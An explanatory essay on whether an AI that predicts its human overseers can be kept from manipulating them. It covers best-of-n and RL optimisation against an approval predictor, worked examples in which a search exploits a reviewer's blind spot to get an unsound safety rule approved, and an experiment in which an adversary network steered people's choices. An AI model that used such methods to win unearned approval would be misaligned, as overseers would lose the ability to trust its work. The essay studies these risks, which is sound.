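# Can accurate prediction of people be separated from the capacity to manipulate them?

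## What is meant by predicting people, and what by manipulating them?

An AI system that can predict how people will respond to its output may also be able to use that output to influence them. AI safety researchers disagree about how closely the two abilities are linked. In a hypothetical case, a company asks a model to design a safety rule for when to cut another AI off from the internet, and the rule takes effect only if a human reviewer approves it. The model has learned from thousands of earlier reviews and can predict fairly reliably how this reviewer will respond to any draft. It can use these predictions to find and fix a paragraph the reviewer would misread, or to find a wording that would lead the reviewer to approve a rule that does not work.

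The case is based on a real goal, which is to have AI do alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. OpenAI announced such a plan in 2023. AXRP's podcast interview *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) explains that a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever would work out how to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human ability, then use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* gives the usual reason for wanting this, which is that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work, possibly in very little time, and human researchers are slow and scarce.

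An overseer is a person who judges an AI's output and decides whether to accept it. An AI can hardly explain new research to overseers without some model of what they know and which claims they will resist. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an encyclopedia entry about an AI that is forbidden to model minds in any detail, says this ban might prevent the AI from manipulating its programmers, but would also rule out some obvious ways of making progress on alignment.

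### Predictors, planners and search

A predictor is a model that takes an input x, such as a situation or a message, and returns the probability P(r | x) of each response r that a person might give. For the reviewer, x is a draft, and a predictor might give one draft a 55% chance of approval, a 30% chance of a request for changes and a 15% chance of rejection. *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Kumar and Garrabrant, uses a very similar example, a highly accurate machine-learning model of whether people would approve of described outcomes.

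Such a function does not rank approval above rejection. A planner adds a goal, compares possible actions by how well their predicted results serve it, and picks the best one. If V(r) measures how much response r serves that goal, the planner picks the draft x with the largest sum, over all responses, of P(r | x) × V(r).

Search means generating candidate inputs and keeping those that score best by some measure. It can be as simple as a person scoring forty drafts in a spreadsheet. If the score is the probability that the predictor assigns to a desired response, the search is optimising against the predictor.

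Developers routinely use a reward model, which predicts human approval, to train an AI or select its outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, developers fit a reward model to people's judgments and then train the chatbot to score well on it. Kumar and Garrabrant worry that a system can overfit to approval in this way, so that its outputs no longer match what people would prefer on reflection. They class this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop reflecting what it was meant to measure once someone optimises for it.

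Predicting what people will do if left alone also differs from predicting what they will do if someone acts on them, which is called interventional prediction. Suppose that long reports are rejected more often, but only because they tend to accompany risky proposals. A predictor that has learned this pattern will be right about past reports, but it will wrongly expect that padding a report makes rejection more likely. Anyone planning how to influence people needs interventional prediction. Some predictions, called performative, change the outcome they predict, as when a reviewer hears that everyone expects a rejection and reads the report more harshly.

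### Three senses of "separable"

Steering means moving people's beliefs or actions toward a chosen target, by fair or unfair means. Whether prediction can be separated from steering depends on which aspects of the two one wants to separate.

An engineer will probably think first of separating the parts of a system. The predictor can run in one program and the process that chooses drafts in another, so that somebody can inspect, restrict or delete the second program. Separation in this sense depends on whether anything, inside the system or outside it, uses the predictor to search for inputs that produce a chosen response.

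A more demanding sense of separation concerns capacities, meaning what a system could do if someone directed it to. Astronomers can predict eclipses but not control them, because they have no way to move the moon. If a system predicts how a person will react to a text, however, and its owner can send that person texts, the owner has a means of influencing the reaction. Separating the capacities would require a system that predicts the reviewer well but that nobody could use to steer the reviewer, however hard they tried.

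A system also has dispositions, meaning what it tends to do when no one directs it. A nurse may know which sentence would frighten a patient into compliance and never say it. An AI might likewise have the knowledge and the planner but not tend to use them on people. One proposed way to produce such a disposition is myopia, in which the system pursues only the immediate result of its present output.

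Answering the question in one sense settles little about the other senses. For example, a saved table of a reviewer's predicted verdicts has no disposition to act and performs no search, but it gives anyone who opens it a capacity to manipulate the reviewer.

### What counts as manipulation

Many kinds of steering are unobjectionable, such as a doctor explaining a diagnosis to a patient. Manipulation is steering that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment, usually without their knowledge. This definition works for most cases, but philosophers dispute the exact definition even for human manipulators, and manipulation by machines is harder to define.

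*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews existing definitions of manipulation, focusing on cases that designers did not intend. It identifies four features in those definitions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward, or lowers its loss, in training. Carroll and colleagues make this more exact with causal influence diagrams, graphs in which arrows run from the system's decisions, through features of the world, to the quantity that training optimises. If a path from decision to reward passes through a person's state of mind, and the system can affect its reward that way, it has an incentive to control that state of mind. Their example is a program that repeatedly picks posts for a user. If training optimises the sum of rewards over all rounds, today's post can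 increase the total by making the user easier to please tomorrow. The system may still fail to act on the incentive because it had too little data or training. Manipulation can also occur without such an incentive, since a language model may imitate manipulative passages in the novels and web pages it learned from.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has *intent* if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They use the term to distinguish systematic patterns from accidents, and make no claim about machine minds. One definition they review, modelled on criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The third requirement involves prediction, so under this definition a system with no model of the reviewer might get a bad rule approved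 by luck, but not intentionally. Checking for intent usually requires access to the system's model of the world, which in a language model is mostly implicit and hard to read.

*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, where people know about the influence and agree to it, and from coercion, where they know about it but do not agree. Manipulation does not require lying. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can talk about recent crashes that really happened.

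It is much less clear what a person has to be unaware of. It could be how the system selects its outputs, how its developers trained it, or that a system is running at all. The reviewer in the opening case reads every word of the draft but does not see that the system chose this wording over hundreds of others because of its predicted effect on the reviewer.

Carroll and colleagues quote a definition of *harm* under which an action is harmful if the person would, on balance, have been better off without it. To apply it, somebody has to choose a baseline for what would have happened without the action. For a social media feed, the baseline could be a random feed, a chronological feed, or no platform at all. People's opinions also change without a system's influence. If they would have become more polarised, whether a system that prevented this harmed them is a political question.

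These features can occur in almost any combination. Suppose a program orders maths exercises so that pupils learn faster. Training rewards it for changing what pupils believe, which gives it an incentive to influence them, and if it plans its sequences ahead, the influence is arguably intentional. But the pupils may well have asked for this, and they learn more mathematics. Carroll and colleagues use the example against researchers who would count all intentional influence as manipulation. Organ-donor forms combine the features differently. Changing the default on a form greatly changes how many people register, because of inertia and the effort of switching. The influence is deliberate, many people will not notice it, and the result may well be good. Whether it is manipulation depends on whether bypassing someone's deliberation is itself a harm.

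Accurate prediction is not one of the four features, since a crude advertisement can manipulate people and an excellent predictor may never be used to influence anyone. But prediction can still affect a system's incentives. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, whereas one whose outputs hardly affect anybody gains nothing in training by trying to influence them. So if better prediction makes influence easier, it can create an incentive where there was none, and may change what the system is disposed to do as well as what it is able to do.

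The threshold for manipulation also need not be the same for an AI as for a human salesman. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than people ordinarily apply to one another.

### Counsel and manipulation

Steven Byrnes, who studies how one might make an AI safe if its motivations resembled those of the human brain, looked for a definition of manipulation that would hold up even when a powerful AI searches for loopholes in it, but did not find one. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he suspects that no further work on the definition will clearly separate manipulation from other influence.

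Manipulation is hard to define because people's goals are partly undecided and shift with what they hear. Defining it as "changing someone's goals" is too broad, since both good advice and brainwashing change what people want. Adding "in a bad way" just restates the problem.

Byrnes argues that what counts as manipulation feels clear because of our intuitions about free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, most people attribute the press to Bob's will and regard Ahmed as his instrument. This assumes that chains of causes begin in a person's will. But Ahmed's desires also have causes, in his biology, his circumstances and what other people have told him. Normally nobody can trace those causes, so people mistake Ahmed's unpredictability for uncaused freedom. A good enough predictor can trace them. Byrnes suggests that, to such a system, a person would be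 rather like a pile of rocks that one is trying to balance, which responds to pushes but which there is no fact about whether it is expressing itself. If he is right, predicting people accurately enough to manipulate them also weakens the concept one would use to forbid it.

He thinks that whether people call an influence "counsel" or "manipulation" also depends largely on whether they like it, which is why a famous self-help book promises to teach its readers to "influence" people rather than "manipulate" them. An AI with strong wishes about the future and a sincere rule against manipulating could likewise shift people's norms a little at a time while classing each step as helpful advice.

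How much the line between counsel and manipulation matters depends on the sense of separability. Anyone who wants to train a system that is disposed to advise and not to manipulate needs the line, or at least a usable substitute. It isn't needed to ask whether a system has the capacity to steer people, since counsel and manipulation are both steering. Byrnes excludes language models from his argument, which concerns AI with direct desires about outcomes. He suspects any system will need such desires to do important new work.

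In a comment on Byrnes's post, Max Harms, who had earlier proposed penalising an AI for any change it makes to a person's values, answered that facts mostly change people's plans rather than their values. Someone who learns that the shop is closed stays at home but still values the same things. An AI that tells harrowing stories about pigs until the listener cares more about pigs has changed the listener's values. Byrnes granted that he may have overstated how much plain facts change what people want. The distinction helps the reviewer, whose question about whether the rule works is largely factual. Another commenter offers a test for such questions, under which an AI counsels if it honestly reports what it expects to happen under each option, and manipulates if it distorts the report to get the choice it prefers. This test seems to miss reports that are true but selective, like the list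 of plane crashes. Harms's penalty is too broad, since, as he admits, it would also discourage changes that people would welcome, such as those that come from learning some history of philosophy.

Another proposal is to check whether a conversation's outcome depends on the listener. An AI with the goal of making everybody want pink ponies will tailor its arguments to each person, and everybody will end up wanting them. An observer can predict how the conversation will end without knowing anything about the person, although the AI may need a very detailed model of that person to bring it about. With honest advice, different people reach different conclusions. This is a good way to detect planning behind a conversation. Its weakness, which the commenter partly concedes, is that good teaching also brings very different people to the same answer when there is a right one.

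Byrnes considered and rejected the idea of an AI that doesn't care what its listeners end up thinking. He thinks the most important use of advanced AI is to discover and explain unfamiliar truths, especially about alignment, and he doubts that an AI can explain anything difficult without caring whether the listener understands. One commenter would let the AI optimise for people fully understanding the evidence and arguments, but not for what they conclude. In the reviewer's case, the AI could search for wordings that leave the reviewer able to answer questions about the rule correctly, but not for wordings that win approval. The AI could still influence the reviewer by choosing which arguments to explain, but much less.

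One proposal is to let the user decide what counts as manipulation. The user might tell an AI never to do anything they would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases. A critic in the thread objects that an AI with another goal, such as getting pink ponies, would then search for ways to influence the user that the user doesn't recognise as manipulation. The user might have no complaint during the conversation, even though they would have objected if shown the whole plan beforehand. The proposal's defender replies that an AI that truly wants to follow the instruction would have no motive to run such a search. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the AI's disposition and whether training can produce the right one.

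One commenter describes, with low confidence, an idea from the Alignment Research Center that tries to address the problem that an AI's action can change the person who judges it. The AI takes an action only if the person's future selves approve of it on the whole, counting the selves that would result from every action open to the AI. For example, an advertisement might be so persuasive that anyone who saw it would want the world full of paperclips. The self who saw it would approve, but the many selves who did not see it would hate the paperclip world when given an honest description of it, so the AI would not show the advertisement. The difficulty is deciding how to weight the selves. If a single experience would make someone care more about cats, and no experience would do the same for dogs, the verdict depends on how much weight goes to the selves who had that experience.

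John Wentworth argues that a clean definition of manipulation exists, though his argument does not supply one. A general intelligence plausibly solves problems by splitting them into subproblems. If the process working on one subproblem could overwrite the goals of the others whenever that was convenient, the system would make no progress on complicated problems. Capable minds must therefore have some way to avoid manipulation, at least among their own parts. Byrnes replies that human planning is not divided into modules so literally, because a person working on one step keeps the larger purpose in the back of their mind, and that purpose constrains the step.

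Abram Demski's suggestion is to stop asking whether an AI manipulated someone and ask whether the change of opinion was legitimate. Demski, in *Legitimate Deliberation*, builds the idea from a relation he calls endorsement. Alice endorses Bob on a claim H if, supposing she learned his probability for it, she would expect to adopt it:

P_Alice(H | P_Bob(H) = p) = p

If we replace Bob with Alice's later self, this becomes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, under which people should defer to their future opinions. The principle has exceptions. For example, people should not defer to their opinions next year about what they ate yesterday, or to their opinions tonight if they will be drunk. Demski calls a process of opinion change legitimate if it respects the principle and illegitimate otherwise. Many people refuse heroin even though they correctly predict that they would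 enjoy it and want more. They do not see that later desire as a correction of their present view, so predicting it accurately gives them no reason to start.

Demski warns against the obvious design, which trains a predictor of what people endorse and then searches for whatever scores highest. The top-scoring option would probably exploit some corner case in how people endorse things. He thinks a system should treat predicted endorsement as a proxy for legitimacy, for instance by choosing at random among the higher-scoring options instead of taking the top one.

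The same fault appears in an AI that trusts all its own future beliefs. Those beliefs depend on feedback from the people who will go on training it, and the AI can act early on whatever feedback it can predict. If the overseers will predictably say on Wednesday that it should have shut down on Tuesday, it shuts down on Tuesday. But it could also manipulate the overseers into giving feedback that approves of the manipulation. Demski's remedy is for the AI to give no weight to conclusions reached in futures where it manipulated the people who train it. He has also sketched a training method in which a fast, capable but untrusted reasoning process learns to predict how a slow, trustworthy one would revise its opinions. In this scheme, predicting human judgment is part of the safeguard.

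Byrnes prefers the word "legitimate" to "not manipulating", but he thinks it describes a complicated bundle of human wishes and doesn't give him the definition he was looking for. Demski more or less agrees. He suspects that legitimacy is as complex as human values, and he lists dozens of signs of it, such as that nobody aimed the reasoning at a particular conclusion, that it survives attempts to disprove it, and that many people can follow it. He admits that a system which rules out many forms of manipulation but misses some could easily end in catastrophe. He hopes that humans and AI could start from a roughly right notion of legitimacy and improve it together. A commenter on his essay doubts that they would converge, because people hold conflicting notions of legitimacy that could lead to quite different end points. That objection is strongest when the question is about values. Whether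 a safety rule works is a factual question, and the reviewer's change of mind can be checked at least roughly by explaining how the AI chose the wording and seeing whether the reviewer still approves.

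## How does a predictor of human judgment become a means of steering it?

A good model of the reviewer in the opening case doesn't by itself change the reviewer's mind. The argument that an AI able to anticipate its overseers can also steer them needs four premises:

1. Accuracy: the predictor is right about the inputs that a search would reach, and not only about ordinary ones.
2. Leverage: some of those inputs move people a long way.
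3. Search: something looks for those inputs, whether it is a program, a training process or a person.
4. Target: the search aims at a response that people would not endorse if they understood how the search had produced it.

If all four premises hold, people end up approving things they would reject on reflection. Accuracy and leverage make steering possible, while the search and target premises concern whether anything uses that capacity and for what purpose. A system disposed to steer people would start the search unprompted.

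Most replies deny only one premise. Critics who dispute the accuracy premise point out that a search favours inputs the predictor overrates, so predictions tend to fail where the search optimises most strongly. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes this effect for large searches against a reward model with a fixed error, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) derives that the safe amount of optimisation grows only logarithmically with the amount of preference data.

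Even on ordinary inputs, the evidence about predicting individuals is mixed. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gave language models a few examples of one person's judgments about harmless and harmful responses, then had them predict that person's other judgments. The predictions beat chance, but did not significantly beat always guessing the person's most common answer. The models date from around early 2025, so current ones may do better. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) found much stronger results for 30 people's image ratings. AI predictions were closer to a person's ratings than other people's guesses were, and closer than the ratings the same person gave later. The people guessing tended to err towards their own tastes.

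The leverage premise can also be tested experimentally. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes studies of public policy, finance and health decisions in Britain, the United States and India. The studies measure how much a model changes what participants believe and do, and separately how often it uses manipulative tactics. A model could score high on one measure and low on the other.

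People who propose using a predictor only as a tool, or training a system only to predict, deny the search premise. Myopic training mostly weakens the target premise. It removes any reason for the system to spend months making the reviewer easier to please, but the system could still try to get today's unsound draft approved.

### Picking the draft with the highest score

Suppose an AI has written 1,000 draft proposals for the safety rule. Of these, 50 are sound, and the reviewer would approve 40 of them. The other 950 are unsound, and the reviewer would approve 38. The reviewer is fairly good and would catch 96% of the unsound drafts. Still, unsound drafts are so common that a draft picked at random from the 78 the reviewer would approve has only a 51% chance of being sound.

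Assume that the predictor's probability of approval, P(approve | x), is exactly right for every draft x, so that nothing below depends on errors in the predictor. The simplest way to turn it into a planner is to choose

x* = argmax P(approve | x),

which means the draft with the highest predicted chance of approval. This is the planner from the previous section with a value of 1 for approval and 0 for every other response. It needs no knowledge that the predictor lacks. A programmer can write it as a loop that scores each draft and remembers the best so far.

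If the highest-scoring draft is unsound at 0.99 and the best sound draft scores 0.95, this planner always returns the unsound one. The 51% figure offers no protection, because it describes approved drafts in general and the planner uses only the top of the ranking. Nobody has to tell the planner to deceive the reviewer for this to happen, because its goal doesn't include soundness.

Training can do the same thing to a language model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) considers a model trained by reinforcement learning only to maximise its expected reward. The optimal model always produces the text with the highest reward, or one of several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. It would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and researchers have seen milder forms of it in translation,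 summarisation and dialogue, where the trained models become repetitive and less fluent. If the reward were predicted approval, the fully trained model would write only the 0.99 draft.

### Drawing several drafts and keeping the best

A planner can't score every possible text. A common shortcut, best-of-n sampling, draws n candidates from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning as the two usual ways to optimise against a reward model.

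Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far this changes the model's output. If p is the old distribution over drafts and q is the new one, the KL divergence is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over drafts x drawn from q, using natural logarithms. It is zero if nothing has changed. If a selection rule keeps one tenth of the old distribution and discards the rest, the divergence is log 10, about 2.3.

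For best-of-n, the usual formula is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from ranking all possible drafts from worst to best, with u, between 0 and 1, as a draft's place in the ranking. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is largest near the top. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under this density, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

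Many papers treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, with 1 preferred. Best-of-n returns 1 unless all n draws are 0, so its probability of returning 1 is 1 − 1/2ⁿ. The true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The derivation above fails here because it assumes that all the draws differ. That assumption is usually good for long texts, and the formula is close as long as n² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1.

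The bound is 1.4 for 10 drafts, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000, so the distribution moves slowly as the search grows. The density also implies that best-of-n cannot make any draft more than n times as likely as before. If the writing model would produce an especially manipulative wording once in a million drafts, a best-of-100 search will select it at most once in ten thousand searches. Beirami and colleagues show that the chosen draft beats a fresh draft at most n/(n + 1) of the time.

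A small search can therefore be much safer than a full one, even with the same predictor and the same goal. Suppose that, apart from the two top drafts, every sound draft among the 1,000 scores 0.797 and every unsound one scores 0.039. This leaves the averages unchanged. The AI draws n drafts from the pool, possibly drawing the same one more than once, and submits the highest-scoring one.

| How the AI chooses the draft | Chance that it is sound | Chance that the reviewer approves it |
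|---|---|---|
| One at random | 5% | 8% |
| Best of 10 | 40% | 35% |
| Best of 100 | 90% | 82% |
| Best of 1,000 | 37% | 95% |
| Highest score in the pool | 0% | 99% |

The chance of approval rises all the way down the table, but the chance of soundness rises and then falls. With 100 draws, the AI will almost certainly find one of the 50 sound drafts and probably miss the single unsound draft that ranks above them. With 1,000 draws, it will probably find the unsound draft too.

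*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found a similar turning point in experiments, a case of Goodhart's law caused by errors in the reward model. In the pool of drafts, the predictor makes no errors, and the problem comes entirely from the reviewer's mistake about one draft. Improving the predictor would fix the failure in the experiments but not the one in the pool of drafts.

### Asking what an approved draft looks like

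Both of these methods contain a step that compares drafts and keeps the best. It is tempting to think that a system without this step can't do a planner's work, but conditioning on an outcome does much of it. By Bayes' rule,

P(x | approve) = P(approve | x) × P(x) / P(approve),

where P(x) is the probability that the system would have written x anyway. Someone might give a language model the heading "Proposal approved by the reviewer" and have it write what follows. If the model is a perfect predictor, it draws a draft from P(x | approve). It has only predicted what a document under that heading would contain, but the user can copy the draft and send it to the reviewer.

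A random draft from the pool has odds of 1 to 19 of being sound. Approval is 20 times as likely for a sound draft as for an unsound one (0.80 against 0.04). Multiplying the odds by 20 gives 20 to 19, the same 51% as before. If the user submits a draft drawn this way, the reviewer will approve it about 44% of the time, compared with 8% for a random draft. So a system that only predicts has raised the chance of a chosen human response more than fivefold.

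The system can get the same distribution even more simply by writing a draft, simulating the reviewer's verdict, and starting again if it is a rejection. Korbak and colleagues describe this kind of filtering as the simplest way to sample from a model updated on a preference. Here it takes about 13 drafts on average.

Conditioning on approval selects much less sharply than maximising it. Conditioning can make a draft at most 1/P(approve) times as likely, or about 13 times in this case, so the 0.99 draft comes up only 1.3% of the time. But the user can condition on a rarer outcome, such as "the reviewer approved it within a minute and persuaded three colleagues". This would favour a narrower set of drafts, possibly including some that work for bad reasons.

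Reinforcement learning from human feedback connects conditioning to maximising. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward r(x), equal to β times the KL divergence from the original model. Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible model under this objective gives each text the probability

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β),

where π₀ is the original model. They read this as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The match with the draft example is exact if r(x) is the logarithm of P(approve | x), though reward models often use other scales. The exponential then becomes P(approve | x) raised to the power 1/β. With β = 1, training gives ordinary conditioning on approval. With β = 1/10, it gives the distribution one would get by conditioning on ten separate approvals, and as β shrinks towards zero it approaches the planner that always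 takes the top draft.

For the pool, the share of sound drafts rises from 51% after one approval to 96% after three, then falls to 86% after ten and below 2% after a hundred. The first few extra approvals remove bad drafts that got through by luck. After that, only the gap between 0.95 and 0.99 separates the leading drafts, and it favours the unsound one. This assumes that all the reviewers have the same blind spot. If their blind spots differed, the unsound draft would not get 0.99 from each of them, and more approvals would keep helping.

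*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also treats training with a KL penalty as a way of conditioning a predictor, and warns that simply maximising a person's confidence "could be quite adversarial". Best-of-n is a similar method. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a version in which the number of candidates is random. For the reward it achieves, this version's divergence from the original model is within 0.007 of the minimum, which is given by the exponential formula above.

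The search premise is therefore harder to deny than it first appears. An engineer may find no separate planning program because training has already done the searching. Beirami and colleagues mention that the developers of Llama 2, Meta's language model, trained it further on best-of-n outputs. After such training, a model can produce in one attempt the kind of text that previously took many. People can also run the search unintentionally. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant point out that developers who reject a flawed design, debug the system and try again are favouring versions whose flaws they don't notice. They think this outer loop exerts weaker pressure than a search inside the system because it repeats less often.

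The remaining term in Bayes' rule, P(x), describes what the system tends to write. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that an output that looks good is more likely to be good if the system knows more about the subject than about its judges. In the pool, suppose the writer learned the reviewer's habits, and the reviewer now approves 20% of its unsound drafts instead of 4%. The reviewer would approve 190 unsound drafts, and only 17% of all approved drafts would be sound. If the writer had instead learned enough about safety rules that half its drafts were sound, and the approval rates had stayed at their original levels, 95% of approved drafts would be sound. The same reviewer's approval can therefore be strong or weak evidence that a draft is sound, depending on what the AI knows.

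### Errors that a predictor can learn

The result in the pool depends on one unsound draft that scores 0.99. Another reviewer might make errors at the same rate but at random, by sometimes clicking the wrong button, and so approve every unsound draft with probability 0.04 whatever it contains. This reviewer would also approve 38 of the 950 unsound drafts on average, and a random approved draft would still be sound 51% of the time. But no unsound draft would score above 0.04, so a planner that picks the highest score could not exploit these errors and would always return a sound draft.

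Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's earliest and most pessimistic researchers, calls human operators "fallible, breakable, and manipulable" in *AGI Ruin*. He argues that the mistakes people make when rating an AI's outputs are mostly regular and predictable. A system that learns to predict their ratings as well as possible will therefore learn the mistakes too, and will correctly predict high scores for outputs that cause them. Greater accuracy makes this worse, since a crude predictor might miss the pattern.

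He also argues that developers can't treat a reward from a human as a reliable sign that the AI did what they wanted. An AI can also get a high reward by deceiving the people who give it, corrupting them, or replacing them with something that always gives the maximum reward. The reward looks the same in each case, so training on it can't by itself teach the AI which way of earning it the developers intended.

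Yudkowsky also has an argument for leverage. People in the thirteenth century who saw the design of an air conditioner would not understand why cold air came out, because it relies on physical laws they did not know. Human minds are also poorly understood, and they respond oddly to some inputs, such as optical illusions and hypnosis. He concludes that a superintelligence could influence people by methods they would not understand even after seeing them. I think almost everyone would agree that this makes unknown weaknesses likely, but optical illusions don't show that a paragraph could reliably make an expert approve a bad safety rule. Experiments are needed to find out how strongly text can affect people, at least for existing AI systems.

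He says more bluntly that the capacities can't be separated, just as nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because the skill is the same. The constructions above fit this comparison quite well, since finding a paragraph that a reviewer would misread takes the same predictor whether the aim is to fix it or leave it in.

### Judging the plan instead of its result

If the problem is the target, one could change what the predicted human judges. Steven Byrnes, in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, builds on Abram Demski's comparison of two approaches. An AI that maximises the evaluation a person will eventually give has a reason to manipulate that person. An AI could instead use the person's current judgment of each plan, before the plan has affected them. A plan to brainwash the person would score very well under the first approach, since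 they would approve once brainwashed, but badly under the second, because hardly anyone wants to be brainwashed.

In the opening case, the input x would be a description of what the AI intends, such as "use this wording, because the reviewer will overlook the gap in paragraph six", instead of only the draft. The reviewer's predicted verdict on that plan is a clear no.

Byrnes gives a human parallel. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and would love his approval. Alex might well get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest, but Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by the plan, so he dislikes it too. Alex's model of Hugh's judgment holds him back from manipulating Hugh.

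Byrnes describes two problems that Demski had raised. First, an AI would have to evaluate plans billions of times, so it would need a learned substitute for the human, which may differ from the human. Second, people can't judge plans that use ideas they have never met, which would limit an AI doing new science. Byrnes doesn't claim to have solved either problem. If the AI searches very widely, some descriptions of plans might themselves mislead the predicted reviewer, and the search and leverage premises would then apply to descriptions too.

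### What "close" means

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant wrote that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." Design space here means the range of systems a team might end up building, arranged by how much each differs from the intended design. Teams misunderstand their own plans and write code with bugs, so they want every design near the intended one to be safe. If the intended system has an accurate model of people, a fairly small mistake might produce a system that uses the model to manipulate them.

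Small mistakes can have large effects on a system trained on human judgments. While OpenAI researchers were training a language model on people's ratings, a code change flipped the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural language. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. Nobody was manipulated, and the problem was obvious from the output, but a bug that aimed the model at covert influence would be much harder to notice.

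One commenter on the essay thought the claim sounded like magical thinking. The commenter imagined Taylor, a data scientist at a police department who sees detectives wasting time on cases that never get solved. Taylor wants to train a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict which crimes are solvable. The commenter argued that nobody would tell Taylor to stop on the grounds that this model is too close in design space to one that tries to commit the perfect crime.

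The objection is right that a predictor can be far from a system that acts on its predictions. Taylor's model has probably learned from a few coarse facts about each case, such as the type of crime and whether there was a witness. A burglar could search it for the combination of facts that makes a case least likely to be solved, but would learn little and would still have to commit the burglary, so the model provides little leverage. Nothing in the police department would run that search.

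The AI that drafts safety rules is different because it can already write text and has a reader. It could move from helpful editing to manipulation just by ranking its drafts by a different quantity. The commenter's example seems to refute the claim that all modelling of people is close to misusing the model, but not the narrower claim that this is true of AI systems that write for the people they model.

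Garrabrant later told Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, that by closeness he mainly meant how hard it is for an overseer to tell two things apart. He still thought a system that models people was more likely to slide into manipulating them, but this was no longer his main point. He guessed that with twenty years of serious effort, researchers might be able to tell whether an AI is thinking about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether an AI that is thinking about people is trying to manipulate them or to help them in the intended way.

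On this version, Taylor's regression is far from alarming, because it has a short list of coefficients that anyone can read. A large neural network that has learned about people from a huge amount of text is more worrying. Two such networks might both predict how the reviewer will read paragraph six, one to make the paragraph clearer and the other to hide a gap. An overseer who found the prediction inside either network would still not know which purpose it served.

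Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to detect in a system that has to think about people anyway, but he was much more optimistic about oversight. Overseers could, for example, examine the concepts a network has learned or test what it would have done in other circumstances. This would be easy in the pool of drafts, because the ranking rule is a line of code and an engineer can read whether it ranks by soundness or by approval. The disagreement is about whether anyone will be able to tell which it ranks by when the rule is spread across the weights of a trained network.

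## Have predictive models of human choice been used to steer real people?

Predictive models of human choice have been used to steer real people, mostly in laboratory tasks far simpler than reviewing a safety rule. In each of these experiments, researchers decided whom to steer and toward what, so the results bear on the accuracy and leverage premises but leave open whether an AI would begin such a search unprompted.

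### Rewards that nobody sees

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, fitted a model to predict people's choices and then used it to try to steer real people. In their main task, a participant chooses 100 times between a left and a right square. A smiley face after a choice means the participant has earned one cent, and a sad face means no reward. Before each choice, a program sets whether each square will pay. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so neither is better overall. It is designed to get the participant to choose one of the squares, the target, as often as possible.

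The predictor was a recurrent neural network, which retains information from earlier inputs. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted it to the choices of 484 people who had done the task without an adversary. Given a person's choices and rewards so far, it outputs the probability of each next choice. They then froze this network and trained a second one, the adversary, to place the rewards. The adversary was trained over repeated runs of the task with the frozen predictor, scoring a point whenever the predictor chose the target. Training it on live people would have been far too slow, since the researchers tried training runs of up to 900,000 steps.

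Finally, they ran the adversary on 157 new people, who made the choices in place of the predictor. The predictor took in each choice as it came, and the adversary used the predictor's internal state to decide where to put the next rewards.

The participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% in simulation, so about three quarters of the predicted shift away from 50% carried over to real people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the gap may be due to differences between the people in the two data sets. Critics of the accuracy premise would add that the adversary may have found sequences of rewards for which the predictor overestimated how often people would choose the target. The researchers knew of this risk and kept the predictor small partly to limit it, giving it only ten memory cells, according to their supplement.

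The adversary exploits the fact that participants see only the chosen square's rewards. A reward on the other square counts toward the quota of 25, but the participant never sees it. The adversary begins by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the person has settled on the target, it assigns rewards to the other square, where they go unseen. Meanwhile it rewards the target only occasionally, to save rewards for later, and does so more often for a while if the person strays. When some simulated people tried the other square, got nothing, and went straight back to the target, the adversary put a reward on the other square for the trial on which they went back.

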